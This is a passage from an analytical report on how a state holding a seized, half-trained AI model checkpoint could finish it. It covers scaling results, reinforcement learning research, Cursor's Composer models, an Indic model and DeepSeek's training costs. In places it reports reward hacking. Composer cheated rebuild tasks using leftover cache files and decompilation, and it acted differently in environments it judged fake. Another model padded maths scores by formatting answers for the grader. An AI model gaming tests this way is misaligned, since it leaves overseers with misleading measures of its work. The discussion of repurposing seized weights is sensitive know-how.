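Decay has a much larger effect on the loss. In the experiments by Yano and colleagues, leaving it out raised the loss by between 0.05 and 0.13 nats, or roughly four to ten times what the formula predicts for 7 trillion tokens. Those models were smaller and used different text, so the ratio is only a rough guide. It still suggests that a host short of time should decay the model early before it worries about completing the planned run. (The undecayed models' better results after fine-tuning are a reminder that a lower loss doesn't always make a better product.)

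Even 0.013 nats is probably an overestimate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that the program that fitted the 2022 values had stopped too soon, and that rounding the published values had further biased predictions. With their corrected values (B ≈ 2,085 and β ≈ 0.366), the difference is about 0.006 nats. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) found that formulas fitted to runs of ordinary length overestimate the benefit of more text in very long runs. At 10 trillion tokens, Trinity had already trained on about 770 tokens for each parameter in use, compared with the usual recommendation of about 20. Newer formulas may do better. On one set of models, the formula in *Skaling* (2026) predicted longer runs with less than half the error of the Chinchilla formula, though it was not more accurate in every test.

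A small improvement in the average can also reflect an important gain. Most tokens are easy to predict, so the improvement could come from the few that determine whether a proof or a program works.

The formula's main limitation for a host is that it assumes the training text stays the same. Trinity gained 17 points on MATH500 between TrueBase and Base. A change of 0.013 nats in loss from more of the same text would hardly explain that, so most of the gain probably came from the learning-rate decay and the larger share of mathematics and code in the later phases.

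Nvidia's experiments also suggest that a small amount of well-chosen text can improve a model late in a run. *Nemotron 3 Super* describes a set of synthetic programming problems totaling only 0.2 billion tokens. When the team reran the last 100 billion tokens of a smaller model's 25-trillion-token run with these problems included, scores on three coding tests rose by one to two points. In another experiment, the team trained the same model on an extra 100 billion tokens, 1 billion of them synthetic multiple-choice questions with worked explanations. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 53.3 to 56.7, but its score on MMLU, which the questions imitated, rose by only 0.3. These gains are small, and the competition has so few problems that one more correct answer would account for the whole rise.

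A host that had lost the project's training text could therefore do reasonably well with a small, carefully chosen collection, and could train on it several times before further passes stopped helping. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a 150-million-parameter model on the same 75 million tokens for 100 passes. Its loss on new text was lowest after 16 passes, then rose. Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones produced a lower minimum, at pass 28. The exact pass counts don't carry over to a half-trained large model, because its starting point would be very different.

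### Moving to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds. A common method has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If every attempt fails, the model has nothing to learn from. A host would need to know whether a checkpoint from partway through pretraining succeeds often enough.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with chess, because a program can check every move and models small enough to train many times can play reasonably well. They first trained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. The training sets ranged from about 200 million to 52 billion tokens, at four tokens per move. They then used supervised fine-tuning on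 worked examples in which the model listed several possible continuations before choosing one. Finally, they trained the models on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning, giving a reward only if the model found every move of the solution.

The researchers ran this last stage on models of four sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters), starting from checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining. In all, they tried 36 combinations. The results fit a simple formula:

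success rate = f(pretraining loss) + g × log₁₀(C/C₀)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. Each tenfold increase in C adds g to the success rate. A lower pretraining loss predicted a higher success rate after reinforcement learning, and this relationship grew stronger as C increased. At the highest compute, ranking the models by pretraining loss gave almost the same order as ranking them by final success (a correlation of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match).

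The slope g was also larger for models that had trained on more tokens, so a checkpoint from early in a run starts lower and improves more slowly. But the slope grew roughly with the logarithm of the token count, so late tokens matter less than early ones. On a logarithmic scale, going from 10 trillion to 17 trillion tokens is less than a quarter of a tenfold increase. If the chess pattern held for Trinity, reinforcement learning would work only slightly worse from the earlier checkpoint.

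Shen and colleagues also asked how to divide a fixed amount of compute between the two stages. With a small budget, nearly all of it should go to pretraining, because reinforcement learning helps a weak model so little. As the budget grows, the best share for reinforcement learning rises, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. They then used the formula to search many more combinations, and estimated a best share of about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model is the best choice, and 28% where a 680-million-parameter model is. This would favour a host that stops pretraining early and uses the saved compute for reinforcement learning, but the budgets they considered were at least a thousand times smaller than Trinity's. The shares are also based on arithmetic operations, which can be a poor guide to time on the chips. Even for the 50-million-parameter model, 2,000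 steps of reinforcement learning took about 160 GPU-hours.

These results are for a single attempt at each puzzle. When the models had 16 attempts and needed only one success, reinforcement learning helped the smallest model but did little for the larger ones, and sometimes made them slightly worse. More pretraining was often the better use of compute.

To see whether the pattern extends beyond chess, the researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from a collection of mathematical web pages. They took 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens and gave each a short decay, fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on about 25,000 mathematics problems. Again, lower pretraining loss predicted better results, and checkpoints with more pretraining improved faster. Because each checkpoint had its own decay, the experiment closely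 resembles what a sensible host would do, but it doesn't show what happens if the host skips the decay.

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to unfinished checkpoints, without fine-tuning them first. Their model also had 1 billion parameters, and its full run was 50 billion tokens. Reinforcement learning on the 4-billion-token checkpoint raised its success rate on the GSM8K word problems from about 2% to 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, checkpoints trained this way did about as well as those given the usual fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, although they had seen no worked solutions during post-training.

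Before 10 billion tokens, however, some attempts failed, depending on the random starting conditions. On harder competition problems, direct reinforcement learning was less effective than fine-tuning. A model four times as large scored higher overall but did not improve more from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning to pretraining did increase the improvement from reinforcement learning. The original corpus was already 20% mathematics, so a checkpoint trained mostly on ordinary web pages might need more preparation.

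A host could test with little compute whether its checkpoint is ready for reinforcement learning. Bansal and colleagues found that checkpoints that more often solved a problem at least once in several attempts did better after reinforcement learning. If the checkpoint almost never solved the problems the host cared about, decaying the learning rate while training on suitable text would probably be a better next step.

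### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities to a model or only makes it more reliable at things it can already do. If it adds abilities, a host with good tasks and graders could make up for some of the missing pretraining. Otherwise, the checkpoint's existing abilities limit what the host can get.

Some evidence points to a ceiling on what reinforcement learning can add to a base model. According to Shen and colleagues, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that base models matched or beat their reinforcement-trained versions when both had enough attempts at each problem, and concluded that the training mainly makes a model more likely to choose reasoning it already favoured. By contrast, Yuan and colleagues (2025) reported that models learned to combine skills from pretraining into new ones. Sun and colleagues (2025)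 saw sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failure on others.

The chess study supports parts of both views. Shen and colleagues compared the probability of each legal move before and after reinforcement learning. On easy puzzles, the training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three choices. It also strengthened wrong moves, which helps explain why success over 16 attempts barely improved. The amount by which training sharpened the model's preferences varied a lot from one position to another, so no single number describes the change in all of them.

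Bansal and colleagues think that the order of the stages explains much of the disagreement. When they fine-tuned first, reinforcement learning raised success on a single attempt but slightly lowered it over 32 attempts, as the sharpening view predicts. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to the checkpoint, both success rates improved. They suggest that a fine-tuned model explores less because it has already been trained on solutions to the practice questions. But fine-tuning had itself greatly improved success over 32 attempts, so these results don't show that a host would do better to skip it.

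Neither study settles whether training creates new abilities or sharpens existing ones, because the answer depends on how many attempts a model gets before it is judged unable to solve a problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.001, that is 3% for 32 attempts and 63% for 1,000. Training that raised p to 0.3 would therefore look like a new ability in a test with 32 attempts and like sharpening in a test with 1,000. The distinction makes mostly no practical difference to a state that can't run 1,000 attempts or can't tell which one is right.

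When results can easily be checked automatically, as in a search for software flaws, a state could run the model thousands of times and keep whatever works, so it might gain more from extra pretraining than from reinforcement learning. An agent that has to complete a long task unsupervised needs to get most steps right the first time, and reinforcement learning helps most with that. These studies used small models, so we can't tell from them how far this holds at the frontier, but the multi-attempt results for Composer 2, a much larger coding model, give some idea.

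## Composer 2: finishing a model that another company trained

On 19 March 2026 Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, released a coding model called Composer 2. Cursor made it by taking Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and training it further on code and programming tasks. After a seizure, a host would similarly have to make something useful out of weights that other people had trained.

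K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model that has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Both figures are about two and a half times Trinity's. Moonshot's paper on K2.5 dates from February 2026, so Cursor probably spent no more than about two months on Composer 2. But Cursor had already built two Composer models and much of the training system.

Cursor's launch post did not mention Moonshot. According to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, the connection became public when a developer found an identifier for K2.5 in a response from Cursor's servers. Willison (2026) quotes Moonshot's reply, which confirmed that Cursor had permission to use K2.5 and accessed it through Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for others.

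### Choosing a model to build on

Cursor chose among three open-weight models using its own tests, which the Cursor Research Team described in *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026):

| Model | Coding knowledge (higher is better) | Error in tracking edits (lower is better) | Loss on Cursor's code, in millions (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 |
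| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 |

The knowledge test used questions that earlier Composer models had needed to look up. The second test required models to reconstruct a file after a long series of edits. The third measured how well they predicted Cursor's private code, which they could not have seen in training. K2.5 won the first test, and DeepSeek V3.2 won the other two. Cursor chose K2.5 because its results were generally strong and it ran efficiently on the company's systems.

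The team ignored tests of agent work at this point because reinforcement learning can change those abilities so much that early scores predict little. A host could not choose its checkpoint, but it could compare the seized one with the best open-weight models, using tests like those the team did rely on. If the open-weight models were clearly ahead, the host could skip finishing the checkpoint.

### More pretraining, mostly on code

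Cursor next continued K2.5's pretraining on a mix of text dominated by code, in three phases:

1. Most of the compute went on passages of 32,000 tokens.
2. A shorter phase used passages of up to 256,000 tokens.
3. A brief round of supervised fine-tuning covered specific coding tasks.

Cursor used a smaller model, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder, to test whether this extra pretraining would improve results later in training. It gave three copies small, medium and large amounts of extra pretraining, then the same fine-tuning and the same number of reinforcement learning steps. The copies with lower loss earned higher rewards at the end. Shen and colleagues had found the same pattern in smaller models, and Cursor's result extends it to real programming. However, Cursor compared only three checkpoints and did not repeat the experiment on K2.5 itself.

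Cursor also added layers that make the model faster to serve. These layers predict several tokens ahead, and the main model checks the predictions together, which is faster than producing the tokens one by one. Cursor trained the layers from scratch to match the main model's predictions, using a checkpoint saved midway through the continued pretraining. A host could prepare to serve its model in the same way while the rest of the run continued.

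### Reinforcement learning in copies of the product

For each task, the training system gave the model a copy of a codebase in an isolated virtual machine, along with the tools that Cursor's users have. The model could read and edit files, run commands, and search the code or the web. The system scored each attempt on correctness, brevity and good engineering practice. The team never trained the model on the same task twice and shifted towards harder tasks as the run went on.

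The copies had to be accurate because, as Cursor's Federico Cassano explained in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, the model can sometimes distinguish a fake environment from a real one, and then tries tricks in the fake one that it would not use in the product. Cursor therefore kept a second copy of its servers running for training. Each of its computing clusters can manage hundreds of thousands of virtual machines and start more than 500 a second. A host that wanted a coding agent would need something like this infrastructure, which a checkpoint does not include.

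Cursor also ran into the routing mismatch that Varun Singh described at Arcee. To fix it, Cursor recorded the experts chosen during each attempt and had the training program use the same ones, apart from a few implausible choices. Training also broke down after roughly a hundred steps when Cursor used a fast approximation of division in one of its low-precision number formats.

The chips that generated attempts were spread across the US and Europe. After each training step, Cursor used ordinary cloud storage to send them only the changes to the weights, compressed to a few gigabytes. A host and its allies could pool their chips in the same way, as long as one site had enough chips for the training.

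The model also picked up bad habits during training, such as writing long chains of reasoning in code comments or using nothing but the terminal. The team watched for these and added rewards to discourage them. To stop the model from spending too long on easy requests, they subtracted a penalty from the reward:

penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x measures effort, a weighted total of things like tokens and tool calls, and k and q set the shape of the penalty curve. One more unit of effort adds about (1 + kx)^(−q) to the penalty. With invented values of k = 1 and q = 0.5, that addition would fall from 1 at x = 0 to 0.1 at x = 99. The penalty for extra effort is therefore smaller on a task that already needs hundreds of steps than on a quick one.

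Both average success and success on the best of several attempts rose during the run. In Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*, Cursor takes this as a sign that the model was learning new ways to solve problems. But a rise over a limited number of attempts is consistent with both sides of the dispute over whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new solutions. The result is still encouraging for a host, because it shows that reinforcement learning on a large model can improve both measures at once.

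### Results

Cursor tested the models in its own software, except that Claude's Terminal-Bench score comes from the public leaderboard. All scores are percentages.

| Model | CursorBench | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 47.3 | 65.1 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 47.9 | 65.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 61.7 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 58.0 | 75.8 |
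| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 66.5 | 76.8 |

CursorBench is Cursor's private test, built from its engineers' coding sessions. Its tasks have short, vague instructions, and a typical one requires changing 181 lines of code. SWE-bench Multilingual consists of repairs to public software in several programming languages, and a typical repair changes ten lines or fewer.

Composer 2 was competitive with the best closed models of March 2026, but how much it improved on K2.5 depends on the test. It gained 25 points on CursorBench, which most resembles its training, 14 on Terminal-Bench and 9 on SWE-bench Multilingual. K2.5 scored higher in Moonshot's own tests, with 50.8 on Terminal-Bench and 73.0 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Compared with those scores, Composer 2 gained 11 points on Terminal-Bench and less than one on SWE-bench Multilingual. Much of Cursor's training seems to have fitted the model to a particular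 product and type of work. A state could do the same for its own purposes, but it could not count on equal gains on other tasks.

### Two more months on the same weights

Composer 2.5 came out on 18 May 2026, 60 days after Composer 2. It started from the same K2.5 checkpoint, as Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* confirms. Scores rose from 61.7 to 69.3 on Terminal-Bench, from 73.7 to 79.8 on SWE-bench Multilingual, and from 52.2 to 63.2 on a harder version of CursorBench. Composer 2.5 scored 63 points on an independent index of coding agents, against 67 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 65 for GPT-5.5 at their highest settings, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

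One of the main changes was using 25 times as many synthetic tasks. In some of them, an AI agent removed a feature from a working program, and Composer had to rebuild it so that the original tests passed. The model got good enough to cheat, in one case by recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another by decompiling a program to reconstruct the missing part.

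The other change dealt with small mistakes in long attempts. Calling a tool that did not exist, for example, hardly affected the final reward when it was one error among hundreds of steps. Cursor inserted a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and recorded how the hint changed the model's predictions. It then trained the model to make the changed predictions without the hint.

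These improvements came without a new base, so a host's first usable model may not be the best its checkpoint can yield. By early December 2026, Composer 2.5 was still the newest Composer listed on Cursor's *Composer* page, but the company's strongest models no longer used K2.5. In May, Cursor was already training a much larger model from scratch with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute. The two companies released their jointly trained Grok 4.5 on 8 July (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company, which gave Cursor access to far more chips. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a later joint model with a still larger base. Borrowed weights gave Cursor a quick way into the market until it had the compute for something bigger. It has also promised more models of Composer 2.5's size.

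### What "a quarter of the compute" means

Reports differ on what Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said shortly after the launch. Particle.news reports him saying that about a quarter of the compute used to train the final model came from the base and the rest from Cursor, while The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) applies the same split to pretraining.

A quarter of the compute is much more plausible than a quarter of the tokens. Moonshot trained K2, the model before K2.5, on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to Digital Applied (2026). If that was only a quarter of the pretraining tokens, Cursor would have had to add more than 46 trillion, which is more than Inkling's entire pretraining.

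K2's pretraining took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations by the formula C ≈ 6ND. If a quarter of Composer 2's compute came from the base, Cursor's own share was at least 9 × 10²⁴ operations, and more if K2.5's additional training is counted. Arcee's cluster of 2,048 B300 chips would need over seven months for that at the speed it reached with Trinity. To finish in two months, Cursor would have needed around 7,500 such chips, and probably more, since reinforcement learning tends to use chips less efficiently than pretraining. This estimate is rough because Robinson's figure may refer to chip time or cost rather than operations.

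Cursor says it contributed 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5, through additional training and reinforcement learning. Build Fast with AI (2026) attributes all of that share to post-training, but part of it was continued pretraining. If compute was counted the same way for both models, Cursor itself used nearly twice as much on Composer 2.5 as on Composer 2.

Neither percentage measures how much of the model's ability came from Cursor. K2.5 scored 47.3 on Terminal-Bench before Cursor began training it. The percentages also depend on how much a developer chooses to spend on post-training, which varies widely. A host with fewer chips could stop much earlier than Cursor did and still have a working model, though probably a weaker one.

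### A smaller effort: the Indic-first model

A model from October 2026 gives a better idea of what a host with modest resources could do. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti et al., 2026) describes how the Indian company Gnani.AI built a model for English and eight Indian languages. The company started from the base version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, so "sovereign" does not mean that the model was trained from scratch or by a government. Because it is a base model, that starting point is closer to a seized checkpoint than K2.5 was. Gnani.AI's additions brought the model to about 32 billion parameters, of which it uses 3 billion for each token.

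Gnani worked with 256 Nvidia H200 chips and published the GPU-hours for each stage:

| Stage | Tokens (billions) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Training the new vocabulary | 3 | 139 |
| Main continued pretraining | 974 | 25,147 |
| Annealing on better text | 195 | 4,988 |
| Long documents | 100 | 4,977 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | – | 17,205 |
| Reinforcement learning | – | 763 |
| Compression for serving | – | 8 |

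The total is about 53,000 GPU-hours, or just under nine days on 256 chips. At the speed Gnani measured in continued pretraining, that is around 5 × 10²² operations, nearly 200 times less than the estimate for Cursor. The total excludes failed runs, experiments and the compute used to translate training data, so the project took far longer than nine days.

The vocabulary stage would matter to a host whose language the original project had neglected. Nvidia's model split many Indian words into several tokens, so they took more time and computing power to process. Gnani added 32,000 tokens and cut the average number of tokens per word by 39%. In the first attempt at training the new tokens, the team meant to freeze the rest of the vocabulary, but a routine part of the optimizer kept shrinking those weights. The model's score on HellaSwag, an English test of common sense, fell from the original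 model's 79% to 34%. The team got back to 79% by restoring the frozen weights after every step and mixing in some English text.

Reinforcement learning took few resources but had a side effect. Gnani rewarded correct answers in mathematics and multiple choice, good tool use and correct formatting, but not replies in the right language. On one set of reading questions in Indian languages, the share of answers in English rose from 9% to 92%. The score on a mathematics test rose from 51% to 86%, but almost all of that gain came from the model putting its final answer in a box, where the grader looked for it. A host that judged its progress by test scores alone could easily miss both problems.

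The finished model scored 5.2 points higher than the model it started from on Gnani's combined measure of Indian-language ability, and 1.7 points lower in English. Larger open-weight models still beat it on both. Seven people are credited as its core team and technical lead, so a small group can adapt a finished base model to local needs. It took Cursor 54 researchers and far more compute to get close to the frontier.

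### What a host would have in Cursor's place

The comparison with Cursor is generous to a host in several ways:

| What Cursor had | What a host would have |
|---|---|
| A finished, post-trained model | A half-trained one, probably with its optimizer state |
| A published architecture | The project's code and settings, if they were on the site |
| Fireworks AI to run the model during training | Its own staff, a domestic company or an ally |
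| Data from a popular product | Government records and whatever domestic companies could share |
| Two earlier Composer models and the system that trained them | Open-weight models, but a new training system |

The architecture is the smallest problem, since a host needs the code to load the checkpoint and could learn a good deal by reading that code. A state under sanctions would have more trouble replacing a hosting partner. The open software for running models is good, but it may not support a new architecture. Reinforcement learning also needs the close match between programs that Cursor worked hard to achieve.

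Cursor's users are a larger advantage. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, reports that Cursor had more than a million a day in March. The company learned from their work what to train on and drew test questions from it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes putting new checkpoints into the product and turning users' responses into rewards, so that Cursor could release an improved version several times a day. A state would have nothing comparable unless it opened the model to the public or worked through a large domestic software company. It would need users less for a narrow purpose such as finding software flaws, because a program can check many of the results.

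A host could use other models to make up for some of the experience it lacks. Cursor uses earlier versions of Composer to set up practice environments automatically. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, groups of AI agents built and tested environments for that model, including some that would otherwise have taken hundreds of engineers months. An open-weight model could do part of this work for a host, but engineers would still have to choose the tasks and catch the cheating.

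The most important difference is that K2.5 was finished. Moonshot had already completed pretraining, learning-rate decay and general post-training, so Cursor started with a model that could follow instructions and use tools. A host would have to complete those stages first. The optimizer state would help it resume pretraining more smoothly than Cursor could from published weights, but this would make up for only a little of the missing training.

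Anyone with the skills and chips to repeat Cursor's work could also download K2.5, or a newer open-weight model, and start the next day. Finishing a seized checkpoint makes sense only if the resulting model would be so much better than one built that way that it justifies the extra months.

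## DeepSeek: what post-training costs and what copying other models saves

Cursor gave only percentages for its compute, but the Chinese company DeepSeek has published the GPU-hours for each stage of training a base model and the reasoning model built on it. These figures understate the compute needed to get from one to the other because they cover only the final runs. US agencies also allege that DeepSeek saved money by copying American models.

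### From V3-Base to R1

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters that uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in under two months, using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was trained from V3's base model and reasons at length before it answers. The figures below come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Costs in both papers are based on a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

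| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost | Compared with V3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 | 100% |
| V3 context extension | 119,000 | $238,000 | 4.5% |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 | 0.2% |
| R1-Zero, a trial reasoning model | 101,000 | $202,000 | 3.8% |
| Making R1's fine-tuning examples | 5,000 | $10,000 | 0.2% |
| R1 itself | 41,000 | $82,000 | 1.5% |

DeepSeek's reported total of 2.8 million GPU-hours for V3 is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general scaling formulas to predict about 2.5 million for such a model.

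V3's own post-training would have taken about two and a half hours on the full cluster. It was probably so short because V3 learned to reason from the outputs of an R1-series model. The V3 total excludes the compute used to train that model, so R1's 147,000 GPU-hours are the better estimate of the compute needed to teach a base model to reason.

Guo and colleagues began with R1-Zero, which they trained by reinforcement learning alone, without any worked examples. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program rewarded those that were correct and properly formatted. The method then compared each answer with the others in its group:

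advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and only correctness counts, each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Over 10,400 steps, which took just over eight days on 512 chips, R1-Zero's score on the mathematics competition AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

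But R1-Zero was hard to read, mixed Chinese with English and followed instructions badly. To make R1, the team went back to V3-Base and took four more steps:

1. They collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct answers, had people and V3 rewrite them in a readable style, and fine-tuned V3-Base on them.
2. They ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
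3. They had the resulting model write about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, added 200,000 examples of other kinds, and fine-tuned V3-Base again on the whole set.
4. They ran a last round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

| Test (scores in %) | R1-Zero | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
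| IFEval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero already had nearly all of R1's mathematical ability, and the later steps mostly made the model usable. A government that only wanted a model to solve problems could therefore have stopped at R1-Zero, after eight days.

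DeepSeek trained R1 on 512 chips, a quarter as many as V3. A host with one of a project's four sites could have repeated R1's whole training sequence in about 12 days. Finishing V3's pretraining from the halfway point would have taken about 15 weeks on the same number of chips. At V3's speed, the second half of its training text needs 1.33 million GPU-hours, nine times as many as R1 used. R1 also had the advantage of starting from a finished base model. Guo and colleagues note that V3-Base had trained on a lot of mathematics and code, which helped it produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to work on.

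### A growing share of the budget

R1 was a specialist by current standards and could not use tools such as search engines. It scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, only seven points above V3. The gain was small because DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on such tasks, since each repair took so long to check.

A year later, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reported 73.1% on the same test and a post-training compute budget of more than 10% of that used for pretraining. If the pretraining figure is the original V3's, the post-training budget was at least 266,000 GPU-hours, nearly twice R1's. DeepSeek thought open-weight models were falling behind closed ones partly because their developers used too little compute for post-training, and it expected that using more would improve reasoning further.

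The base models have grown too. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses 49 billion parameters for each token and trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, its pretraining took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, three times as many as V3's. If DeepSeek again used a tenth as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, post-training would take about 790,000 GPU-hours at the speed of V3's pretraining, more than five times R1's total. Some developers use a far larger share. Cursor said its own training, which included more pretraining, made up about three-quarters of the compute for Composer 2.

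R1's $294,000 is therefore best treated as the cost of training a model to reason at an early-2025 level. A host that wanted a current agent should expect to spend several times as much.

### What the GPU-hours leave out

DeepSeek cautions that the V3 total excludes earlier research and test runs. R1's total also leaves out the team's first trials of its methods, which used a 30-billion-parameter model and older chips.

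The Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, described this kind of trial and error in *Olmo 3* (2025). Post-training its 32-billion-parameter model took about nine days. The institute ran each stage several times with different settings, because theory is still a poor guide to which settings suit a given base model. Testing the checkpoints also used a lot of compute, since reasoning models write long answers. A host would have to do the same for a checkpoint its engineers had never worked with.

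Salaries probably cost more than the chips. Guo and colleagues list 18 core contributors to R1. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, puts the pay of DeepSeek's junior researchers at $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Even at junior pay, 18 people would cost $1.8 million to $3.6 million a year, or 6 to 12 times R1's GPU bill.

DeepSeek trained V3.2 on about 85,000 practice tasks: 50,000 web searches, 25,000 software repairs, 6,000 problems to solve by running code, and 4,400 general tasks such as planning a trip. For the repairs, DeepSeek went through millions of bug reports and fixes on GitHub and had an AI agent rebuild the software that each one applied to. It kept a repair only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and caused no passing test to fail.

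The general tasks were fully synthetic. An agent filled a small database, wrote tools for searching it, and set a problem and a program to check the answer. It then made the problem harder step by step. DeepSeek kept only the tasks that V3.2 could solve at least once in 100 attempts, which left 1,827 environments. Little of this work is in the checkpoint, though some of it may be on the site's disks.

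Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much research compute goes into the runs that produce released models:

| Company | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

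Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese companies that disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu, who work with Epoch AI, compared this spending with the estimated cost of the models each company released, allowing a delay of one quarter. They converted a model's training compute into money like this:

cost = operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation) × price per GPU-hour

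Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's top speed that training achieves. The article assumes 15 to 35% utilisation for pretraining and $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, and bases its estimate on 50,000 runs of the calculation with different values. If V3 had used ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, its pretraining would have taken 2.6 million GPU-hours at 35% utilisation and 6.2 million at 15%. The post-training estimate is even less certain, because the article gives the range for reinforcement learning as 5 to 20% in its main text but 1 to 10% in its appendix.

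MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to about 12%, with a range of 6 to 24%. This estimate is probably too low, because the spending total still includes research on video.

With these shares, the $5.9 million for V3 and R1 would imply total research compute of $26 million to $61 million. A host wouldn't need to repeat all of that, because the project would already have settled the architecture and the pretraining method. If the project's records were on the site, the host could also read what had failed. Most of the remaining experiments would be about post-training.

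Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because they can copy what works. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to tell whether it holds in general.

### How one model helps to train another

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists four things a stronger model can provide: new training examples, step-by-step reasoning, cleaner versions of existing data, and grades for reinforcement learning.

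R1 shows how much the reasoning examples can do. Its 800,000 fine-tuning examples come to about 4.3 billion tokens. Guo and colleagues used them to fine-tune smaller models, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen family. Epoch AI compared the results:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (37 billion parameters in use) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
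| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The 32-billion-parameter copy came within ten points of R1 on all three tests. The smallest copy did well only on the easiest test, so training on examples can't make up for a weak base model.

Such examples are now very cheap. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) gives an off-peak price of $0.60 per million output tokens for that model, which DeepSeek released in September with open weights. At this price, 4.3 billion tokens cost about $2,600. Discarding wrong answers would multiply the cost, but any government could still afford it. Choosing good questions and checking the answers would take more effort.

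Grading is harder to get right. A short program can check a sum, but CNAS points out that judging whether an AI agent has correctly moved a whole codebase to another programming language takes a very capable model. DeepSeek's own models do much of the grading. V3 judged some of R1's answers against reference solutions, and V4 learned to use written criteria to grade its own answers to open-ended requests, which reduced the need for human labels.

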